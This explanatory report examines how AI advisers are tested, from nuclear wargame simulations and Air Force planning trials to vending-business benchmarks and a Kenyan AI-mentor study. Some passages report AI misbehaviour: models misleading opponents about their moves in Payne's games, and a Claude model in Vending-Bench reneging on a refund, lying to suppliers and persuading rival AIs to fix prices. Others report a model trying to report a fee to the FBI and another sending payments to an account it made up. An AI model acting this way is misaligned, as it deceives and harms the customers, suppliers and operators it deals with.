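Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, where knowing when to stop matters. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models, all now well out of date. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times, and one of the scenarios began with no conflict under way.

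In the simulation, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.2% of their actions or fewer. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. The simulation had no victory condition, so the models weren't escalating to raise a win rate. But the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting aims, and they didn't test enough versions without such conflicts to show how much these aims contributed to escalation.

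*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used games with winners and losers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games across seven scenarios, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

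No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the step for a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher steps are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear action by one to three steps.

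The models also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but usually went further than announced once it moved towards nuclear weapons. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign on the last one. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether the model had planned it. GPT-5.2 announced the same attack it chose that turn, which counts against planned deception.

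Much of this behaviour was a good way to win because the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead, and in some scenarios the side with more territory at a deadline won. Threats to destroy cities had limited effect on territory until somebody used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. Deaths were not part of the victory conditions, and a country could even win by attacking the other's capital and cities, unless the other launched the same attack in the same turn.

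The models received the result of each turn, though not the numbers behind the menu. Some of their instructions also encouraged them to use nuclear weapons. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, the instructions told both sides that "success requires decisive nuclear action". These games are therefore weak evidence that models would use nuclear weapons in a crisis whose rules didn't favour doing so.

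Yet the rules can't explain everything, because the three models played so differently under them. These are their records against one another:

| Model | All games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6–6 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4–8 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and won 75% of its games. Anyone choosing an adviser for a long crisis by win rate would have rejected GPT-5.2 because it was restrained.

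Each model played few games. The Wilson interval for Claude's overall win rate is 39% to 86%, and Gemini's is 14% to 61%, so the tournament doesn't establish which model is better. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from the others, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 changed.

GPT-5.2 also played one game against a copy of itself. For 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, while one of them slowly lost territory. The tournament still counted a winner and a loser, though many real governments would consider the result good for both sides compared with most of the other games.

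### The models or the goal?

Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear wargaming, object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* to treating such games as evidence about real nuclear crises. They argue that wargames exist to reveal how people make decisions, so replacing the people with language models produces data about language models instead.

They also suggest that models might escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve in depth but has much less on ending a war or living with defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. They express their doubts in private meetings, and the records of those meetings probably don't reach the training data.

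The objection is a good reason not to use Payne's games to forecast what a president would do. It matters less to a president considering a model's advice, since she needs data about the model. The explanation about training data is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer no experiment to test it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports games that point to a different cause. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own aims. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

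An instruction to prevail started a nuclear war, while extra weapons did not. If this result holds up, an adviser's behaviour could depend heavily on how an official words the request. Asking "How do we win this dispute?" might produce much more dangerous advice than asking "What should we do about it?"

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't rule out the training data as the cause. Unlike in Payne's game, their players could set their own goals and propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers could run all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. With about 25 games of each, they would probably detect a large effect, such as a rise in nuclear use from 20% of games to 60%.

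Human players escalate too. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants in a set of crisis simulations felt a natural pull to escalate once the conflict threatened to become a regional war, although they didn't expect to gain much by it. League and Dawson point out that wargames in general push players towards action, so some of the escalation may come from the games. To find out how much, researchers would need to have people play the same game as the models, as in the Taiwan crisis experiment described earlier.

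### An adversary with limits

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which the AI did have political limits. *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe's 2026 report on the game, describes how ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the opening scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's economic zone, with a naval escort, and NATO has to decide whether the platform is a business venture or a military move.

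The organisers gave the model a set of Russian priorities and a weight for each of the institutions that influence Russian decisions, with the most weight on Putin's regime. They also built an escalation penalty into its scoring. The penalty was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval from China and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to weigh these risks against Russia's potential gains and make one national decision.

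ChatGPT kept up the pressure throughout the game without starting open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also stopped exporting Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

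The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited force. They were less convinced that Russia would be so reasonable. The simulated Russia never made a nuclear threat or lashed out, and one expert remarked that people don't always associate logic and restraint with the Kremlin. Players also felt that Russia would have increased the pressure whatever NATO did. They often couldn't tell what its aims were, because the model's output described the effects of its moves but not the reasons for them.

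It also made factual errors. For example, it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing an international convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones.

Wolfe thinks the escalation penalty helped to keep Russia below the threshold of war. That is likely, but the organisers played the game only once, so they had no run without the penalty for comparison. Wolfe also blames the penalty for some of Russia's unrealistic caution. Officers who trained against this simulated Russia might be unprepared if the real one took bigger risks. A penalty that makes an adviser safer can make a simulated enemy less believable, so designers need to set it separately for each role.

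### Civilians in wargames

Military models can leave civilians out entirely. Lanchester's equations contain only two armies, and a model with no civilians could pass all three tests that Trevor Dupuy proposed for combat models.

Other professional games include civilians in the setting. Millennium Challenge, for example, simulated civilian traffic, and the fleet's defences kept firing at it. A human umpire can also announce that a strike has hit a hospital and make the players deal with the consequences. But these events affect a win rate only if they change who wins.

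Computers may make civilian suffering easier to ignore. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suspected that computer models give too little weight to consequences that aren't material, and that players need to feel how serious their decisions are.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) directly measured how often language models chose to attack civilians. Drinkall adapted the simulation by Rivera and colleagues so that one model controlled six fictional countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran the simulation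 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, setting the war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

He used two measures of legal risk. One counts attacks on purely civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. The other counts strikes on dual-use targets, which can be legal if the target makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. Only people can break these laws, so the measures show how often a model chose an action that could be illegal if a commander approved it.

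| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The differences in dual-use strikes could easily be luck. There is much stronger evidence that Llama was more likely than the other two to attack a civilian target at least once. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

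To measure moral harm, Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll, the average of three real attacks on similar targets. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed the worst behaviour.

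This average is seriously flawed because it ignores the number of strikes. A model that killed 500 people by bombing 100 bridges would average 5 deaths a strike and appear less harmful than one that killed 30 people by bombing a single railway station. The measure also assigns zero expected civilian deaths to strikes on military targets, even though bombing a weapons factory can kill people who live next to it.

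Drinkall acknowledges other limits. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and no human players faced the same choices. All three models are now old. The study had no victory condition, so it can't show whether the models that killed fewer civilians would have won less often. But a win rate would not have shown any of the differences that Drinkall found.

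### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

A count of targets struck would have gone up by one when the missiles hit the school. A more careful count would record the school as a mistake, but if the other 999 targets in a campaign against 1,000 were correct, the success rate would still be 99.9%.

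The reason the missiles hit the school is less certain. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's openly partisan newsletter retells this account under a headline that blames only AI. It adds that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, reports that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that the Pentagon had not yet released the results.

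Drinkall's list of American military AI projects includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which became available for classified work in 2024. Claude's role in this strike, if any, is unknown.

None of the press reports connects the strike with a simulation or a win rate. But the strike is a clear example of a disaster that a measure of military success can miss, whatever part AI turns out to have played.

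### Putting limits and harms into the score

A defender of simulation scores can reply that designers should simply include these things:

score = chance of winning − c × chance of a wider war − k × expected civilian deaths

Here c is the penalty for a wider war and k the penalty for each civilian death, both measured in victories. This score lets a computer count more than wins. A system trained on it would learn to avoid wider wars and civilian deaths, to the extent that the simulator represented them.

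Somebody still has to choose c and k. Suppose c is 3, and plan A kills 400 civilians on average while plan B kills 900, not counting deaths in a wider war. Then A scores 0.40 − 400k and B scores 0.56 − 900k, so B is better only if one victory is worth more than 3,125 civilian lives. An engineer has no authority to make that judgement, and few politicians would want to put it in writing.

Governments already put numbers on civilian deaths. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an attack that planners expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, according to earlier research on American targeting that Drinkall recounts. That number determined who had to consider the attack, not how many deaths were acceptable.

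Weights that look reasonable can produce odd rankings. Rivera and colleagues combined each country's actions into an escalation score, with 60 points for a nuclear attack, 28 for other violence and 4 for posturing, such as a show of force. Fifteen acts of posturing therefore count as much as a nuclear attack. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4 scored 9.8 on average without any violent acts. Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons but scored only 4.4, partly because it took far fewer actions overall. The researchers also published results with other weights and separate counts for each type of action, so readers can spot the problem.

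The averaged penalty in the Arctic game could similarly hide a danger. If each risk runs from 0 to 1, a plan with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and 0.1 for each of the other two risks averages about 0.37. A plan with 0.37 for all three has the same average, but the first plan is much more likely to start a war.

Instead of penalizing a plan for the risk of widening the war, a government can set a limit, such as rejecting any plan with more than a 5% chance of doing so. A limit suits many political decisions better, since a president may forbid attacks across a border regardless of what they would achieve. But with a limit, the optimizer's curse can let overly risky plans pass. A plan with a true risk of 10% still has about a 6% chance of widening the war in five or fewer of 100 simulated runs, so a staff that tests 100 such plans should expect about six to pass.

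Analysts can also show the commander separate figures for how often each plan wins, how often it widens the war and how many civilians it kills. They don't need weights to discard a plan that is worse than another on all three. The commander has to choose among the remaining plans herself, but she can see the trade-offs between them.

All of these methods depend on the simulator estimating the harm correctly, and the worst harms are often rare. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs will include no nuclear war (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). More runs would help only if the simulator gets that 1 in 1,000 chance right. The true chance depends on how leaders would behave when frightened, which is among the hardest things to simulate.

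Civilian deaths are easier to model, since analysts have records of past attacks, but an estimate depends on knowing what is at the target. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, American planners may have believed the school in Minab was a military site. A simulator using the same information would have recorded a hit on a military target and no child deaths, and a larger k would not have changed that result.

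## How good has AI advice been when experts judged it or people acted on it?

Air Force evaluators have rated the best AI battle plans well above plans by human officers, but nobody has tested those plans against an opponent. When people have acted on AI advice, the results have depended heavily on who they were. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, the advice harmed owners who were already struggling and probably helped those who were doing well. There is little public evidence on how AI strategic advice has worked out when leaders followed it in real wars.

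### The Air Force's planning experiments

In April 2025 the US Air Force held the first of its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing AI tools for a narrow planning job, and military crews try the tools in simulated combat. The jobs come from an Air Force model that splits command into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

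In the first round, a crew worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions, with about as many errors as humans made (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*). Because the AI run came second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

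In the second round, DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to pick the best available weapons for each target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. He added that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

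In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the general gave the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. These weapons home in on heat, which clouds can hide. An officer who knew the weapon and remembered the forecast would reject the plan at once, but a tired one might approve it because the rest of it made sense.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It reports that the software was as accurate as the humans after only two weeks of development. This doesn't contradict the general, because the humans made mistakes too. The article also gives an estimate that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case, but the crews used the tool without that change.

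Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 solutions to each problem would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000, but the tools ranked their suggestions, so an officer could look at only the first few. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the top suggestion was valid, which the Air Force hasn't published.

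More options can still help. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a sergeant who took part said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a surveillance plane. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew, but he had little training in using other services' equipment. If a tool suggests the satellite, that advice is useful to him even if most of the tool's other suggestions are poor.

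### What 97% viable means

The third round, in September 2025, produced the most striking result. The tools had to write fuller plans, adding the refuelling, jamming and intelligence support that an attack needs. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these figures:

| | Time to produce plans | Plans rated viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI tool | Under a minute | 97% |
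| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The Air Force ran the experiment, rated the plans itself, and wants to develop such tools. It hasn't said how many plans it rated or whether the evaluators knew which ones came from AI. Luck is still unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only about 30 plans on each side, the Wilson intervals would be roughly 83% to 99% for the AI and 31% to 66% for the humans.

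Six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and the 97% is the best tool's score. Picking the best of several biases that score upward somewhat, and the comparison doesn't show how a typical tool would do against a typical planner. The other tools' scores are not public, and a commander who bought one of those tools at random might get much worse plans.

The humans also worked at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, were deliberately outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, used unfamiliar unclassified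 data and had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read.

The AI tools received the same documents, but the company behind the best one had cleaned every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. A human team with a week to prepare its own notes might have scored well above 48%. But real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, short deadlines and junior staff, so a tool that keeps track of every missile's range could be very valuable.

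A viable plan is presumably one that the available forces could carry out using sound tactics, which is a minimum standard. A plan to bomb a bridge can include enough fuel, the right weapons and good timing, and still be a mistake because the enemy has stopped using the bridge. The briefing also included the commander's aims, so the tools didn't have to advise on whether to attack at all. The Air Force's call for companies to take part, which BidNet Direct reposted, listed speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as measures for the software. None of these would show whether a plan achieved anything worthwhile.

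The simulation left out most of the weather, the source of the infrared mistake two months earlier. Organisers announced weather effects, such as a closed airfield, themselves. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

The opponent also had no chance to respond to the plans. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) shows on a very small scale how this can matter. The researchers generated one Blue plan for each of 50 made-up scenarios and tested it against a Red plan in a simple combat model. Blue won 92% of the battles when Red used the first plan it drew at random. The same Blue plans won 82% when Red drew eight plans and used the one with the highest quality score.

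This is a toy model, and the difference is five battles. But Red's improvement was about as crude as possible. A plan's quality score in this benchmark doesn't depend on what the other side does, so Red was only choosing a better plan in general, while a real enemy could look for the particular weakness in Blue's plan.

Two later rounds have produced less information about quality. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one experiment. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and could do five or six in that time with the software. The crews acted as expert evaluators while developers sat behind them and made changes. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it makes the crews less independent judges of the final version. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in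 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions.

The July 2026 round used harder problems. Crews had to weigh trade-offs with no perfect answer, and the rules about when they could use force changed as they worked. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability figures for that round. Such problems are closer to strategy, and evaluators will probably find them harder to score because good officers may disagree about the right answer.

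### A simulated shop and a real one

Unlike a war plan, a plan for a small business can be tested in the real world at low cost. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has measured how AI systems perform in both a simulated vending business and a real one. In both, the AI ran the business itself instead of advising an owner.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described the simulation, Vending-Bench, in early 2025. An AI starts with $500 and must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But Claude was erratic. Its worst run ended with less than it started with, and in one run it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

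The simulation used equations to calculate how much customers bought, based on the price, the weather and the day of the week. It included no conversation between customers and the shopkeeper.

That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model lost money, largely because customers could talk to it and persuade it to give them discount codes and free items. After one customer asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, and others joined in, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it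 had made up.

The shop was a single trial and used a different model from the one that averaged $2,200 in the simulation, so the two results don't precisely measure the gap between simulated and real performance. But many of the losses clearly came from the model agreeing to friendly requests, which the simulation didn't test because its customers responded only to prices.

Later models narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had mostly disappeared in a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Some of the improvement came from better tools and stricter procedures, such as making the AI check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But the AI was still ready to agree a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. A version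 in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. Journalists persuaded it to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Scores in the simulation kept rising. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000 in a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. The AI made some of the money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it sought lower prices by falsely telling suppliers that it bought only from them. In a variant where several AIs ran competing vending machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

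The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which partly explains this conduct. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified its environment as a simulation, so it might behave better with real customers. But a business owner who copied its methods could face lawsuits and a prosecution for price-fixing, and the model's score did not account for those risks.

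### Advice for Kenyan businesses

The best evidence on what happens when people act on AI advice comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

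The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an AI mentor, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions about small businesses in Kenya, so that it would suggest borrowing from family or a savings group instead of raising venture capital. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 owners received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. Both groups reported their revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and up to four over the next two months or so, and 97% of owners completed every survey.

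The table combines estimates from the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, with p-values from its appendix. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the mentor had no effect. These p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested several effects.

| Owners | Effect of the AI mentor on revenue and profits | p-value |
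|---|---|---|
| All | None detected | 0.32 |
| Below the median before the trial | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Above the median before the trial | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

The evidence that AI advice hurt weaker businesses is stronger than the evidence that it helped successful ones, even though the estimated benefit is larger than the estimated harm. Successful businesses' results varied more, so an effect on them is harder to detect. The difference in effect between the two groups is fairly well established (p = 0.02), and the researchers preregistered that comparison.

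Experts reading the mentor's answers would probably have missed this, since the two groups received much the same advice. The groups also sent similar numbers of messages about similar topics. A program trained to tell the groups apart by the answers they received was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

Owners received about 24 suggestions on average and had to choose among them, and the two groups used the advice differently. Weaker owners with the mentor were about 12 percentage points more likely to report advertising or cutting prices, over a base of 39%. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

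Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at picking out good suggestions and carrying them out. This part of the study was exploratory, and it relied on owners' short descriptions of what they had changed. Their circumstances may also have mattered, because the same advice can suit one shop and ruin another. Suppose two shops both sell an item for 100 shillings and cut the price by 10%:

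- The first shop buys the item for 40 shillings. Its profit per sale falls from 60 to 50, so it needs to sell 20% more to earn as much as before.
- The second shop buys the item for 80 shillings. Its profit per sale falls from 20 to 10, so it needs to sell twice as many.

An adviser who knew each shop's costs could work this out, but the mentor had only the information owners gave it. An owner who doesn't realise that costs matter here may not mention them.

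The trial took place in 2023, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they may give fewer bad suggestions and ask for missing facts more often. David Holtz, one of the researchers, said in a Columbia Business School account that users need some expertise to benefit from the AI, and that some evidence suggests human coaches can help those who lack it. He put the cost of the mentor at only a few dollars per person, so even a modest improvement for the weaker owners could make it worthwhile.

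### What the user adds

The same advice can help or harm, depending on the user's judgement. Suppose an adviser makes ten suggestions. Seven are good and gain the user 2 points each, while three are bad and lose the user 5 points each. Someone who follows all ten loses 1 point overall (14 − 15), while someone who rejects the three bad ones and follows the rest gains 14.

If nine of the ten suggestions were good, the first user would gain 13 points and the second 18. A better adviser reduces the need for a skilled user, especially if it leaves out the worst suggestions. When most suggestions are sound, people lose little by accepting them all, which may be why earlier experiments with AI assistance on narrower jobs, such as customer support, usually found that the least skilled workers gained most.

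A user who ignored half of the original ten suggestions at random would still lose half a point on average. Users have to be able to tell when the adviser is wrong, which is hardest on the unfamiliar problems where advice is most welcome. In the third DASH experiment, the officers who would have had to check the AI's plans came from the same crews whose own plans were viable only 48% of the time. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the experiment didn't measure how many bad plans the officers would catch.

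Experience with a tool can make people trust it too much as well as too little. A lieutenant in that experiment began as a sceptic and came to trust the AI more, although she described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions". Her trust was reasonable because she treated the plans as drafts to finish. An officer with ten minutes instead of an hour might send a draft unfinished, and it could leave out something important, such as the weather.

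People can also misread good advice. If crews under pressure misremember a briefing, they can misremember a recommendation too. They might recall that aircraft should leave at six but forget that this depends on a tanker arriving first. When a system plays its own moves, nobody has to interpret or remember its advice, so its win rate doesn't measure the effect of these mistakes.

### Advice in real wars

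Armed forces now use AI in operations, but very little public evidence shows whether its advice improved their decisions. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports a claim by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, that an AI tool saved many aircraft in the 2026 war against Iran. He may well be right, but he was praising a tool his own service had adopted. Checking the claim would require knowing what the crews would have done without the tool and how many aircraft they would have lost.

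NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which supports commanders' decisions, was fully operational after extensive testing, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Headquarters had used it in exercises. This suggests that NATO finds the system useful enough to adopt, but it doesn't show whether commanders who follow it win more often or make fewer mistakes.

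Failures are hard to interpret too. For example, it is still unclear how much AI was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. If an analyst approves a bad target that an AI suggested, the AI, the data or the analyst may be at fault, and a single case rarely shows how much each contributed.

Most of these systems also help with questions such as which target to strike or which route to fly. These differ from strategic questions such as whether to start a war, what to demand and when to accept a settlement. A government that had asked an AI about strategy would have good reasons to keep both the advice and its own response secret.

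## Which tests would show more than a win rate does?

The most useful test of an AI adviser is one that poor advisers usually fail. Poor advisers can often do well in a simulation, so a high win rate should change our opinion of a system only a little. Stronger tests include paying skilled opponents to beat the system and giving its advice to some players but not others.

### How much a pass should change our minds

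Suppose a new adviser has a 30% chance of being good, meaning better than the current planners, and that good advisers pass the simulation 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such advisers, 270 of the 300 good ones and 420 of the 700 poor ones would pass. Only 270 of the 690 that pass are good, so a pass raises the chance that an adviser is good from 30% to 39%.

If poor advisers pass only 20% of the time, 140 of them pass, and the chance rises to 270/410, or 66%. The general rule is

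odds after a pass = odds before × (chance a good adviser passes ÷ chance a poor one passes)

Changing the test so that more good advisers pass helps much less. If every good adviser passed but 60% of poor ones still did, a pass would raise the chance that an adviser is good to only 42%.

Nobody knows these pass rates for real AI advisers, but testers can estimate them roughly by including advisers they know to be poor. One might always recommend attacking, and another might exploit a known error in the simulator. If these advisers pass, the test is too easy.

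The tests below catch different kinds of poor adviser:

| Test | Poor advisers it can catch | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents paid to find flaws | Those with weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss | Skilled people's time and computing power | The opponents may stop too soon |
| Changed rules and several simulators | Those that exploit one simulator's errors | Building and checking the simulators | Simulators can share errors |
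| Separate scores for each aim | Those that win at too high a price | Little, if the simulator already records the harm | The simulator may estimate the harm badly |
| Advice for some players only | Those that play well but advise badly | Hundreds of games | Players may not behave like real leaders |
| Blind expert review | Those with bad reasons for their plans | Experts' time | Experts can share a mistaken belief |
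| Forecasts of future events | Those that misjudge what is likely to happen | Waiting for the events | A good forecaster may still choose badly |
| A few real trials | Those that succeed only in simulation | Money, time and sometimes danger | Real trials of war plans are rarely possible |

### New opponents and new simulators

An organiser can look for the hidden weaknesses measured by exploitability by hiring opponents whom the developer has never met. It should pay them for each new kind of flaw they find, because paying for every win would encourage them to repeat the first trick that works. The opponents should have a copy of the system to practise against and permission to plant false reports among the documents it reads, as a real enemy might. If they find nothing, the result means little unless the organiser publishes how long they tried and how much computing power they had.

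Testers can change the rules to find out whether a system has learned general principles or only the habits of one game. For example, they could halve a missile's accuracy and tell the system about the change. A good system should rely on the missile less, while one that has only learned a winning routine may recommend the same attack. The changes need to be realistic, because a system that fails under absurd rules could still be useful in practice.

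Several simulators are better than one if they have different errors. Suppose a poor adviser has a 60% chance of passing in each of three simulators, a good one has a 90% chance, and the results are independent. The poor adviser would then have a 22% chance of passing all three (0.6³), and the good one 73% (0.9³), so three passes would raise our estimate of the chance that the adviser is good from 30% to 59%. But if the three simulators share the same casualty equations, a poor adviser that exploits those equations will pass all three. In the worst case, three passes would raise our estimate only to 39%, the same as one pass.

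Testers should also report wins, wider wars and civilian deaths separately for each simulator. They should decide in advance what would count as a failure on each measure, or they may be tempted to excuse a bad figure once they have seen a high win rate.

### Giving the advice to some players and not others

The most direct way to measure the effect of advice is to give it to randomly chosen players and compare their results with everyone else's, as the trial with Kenyan businesses did. A third group should get extra time to reconsider their plans without advice. Otherwise the adviser may get credit for an improvement that came from the extra thinking.

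Such trials would need about 390 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in players' win rate from 50% to 60%. Organisers could also give some players deliberately bad advice and count how often those players follow it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, ran a trial of this kind with AI players in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. In each of 76 game worlds, the same language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played from turn 60 to turn 210 once without advice, once with advice from another copy of itself and once with advice from Kimi K3.

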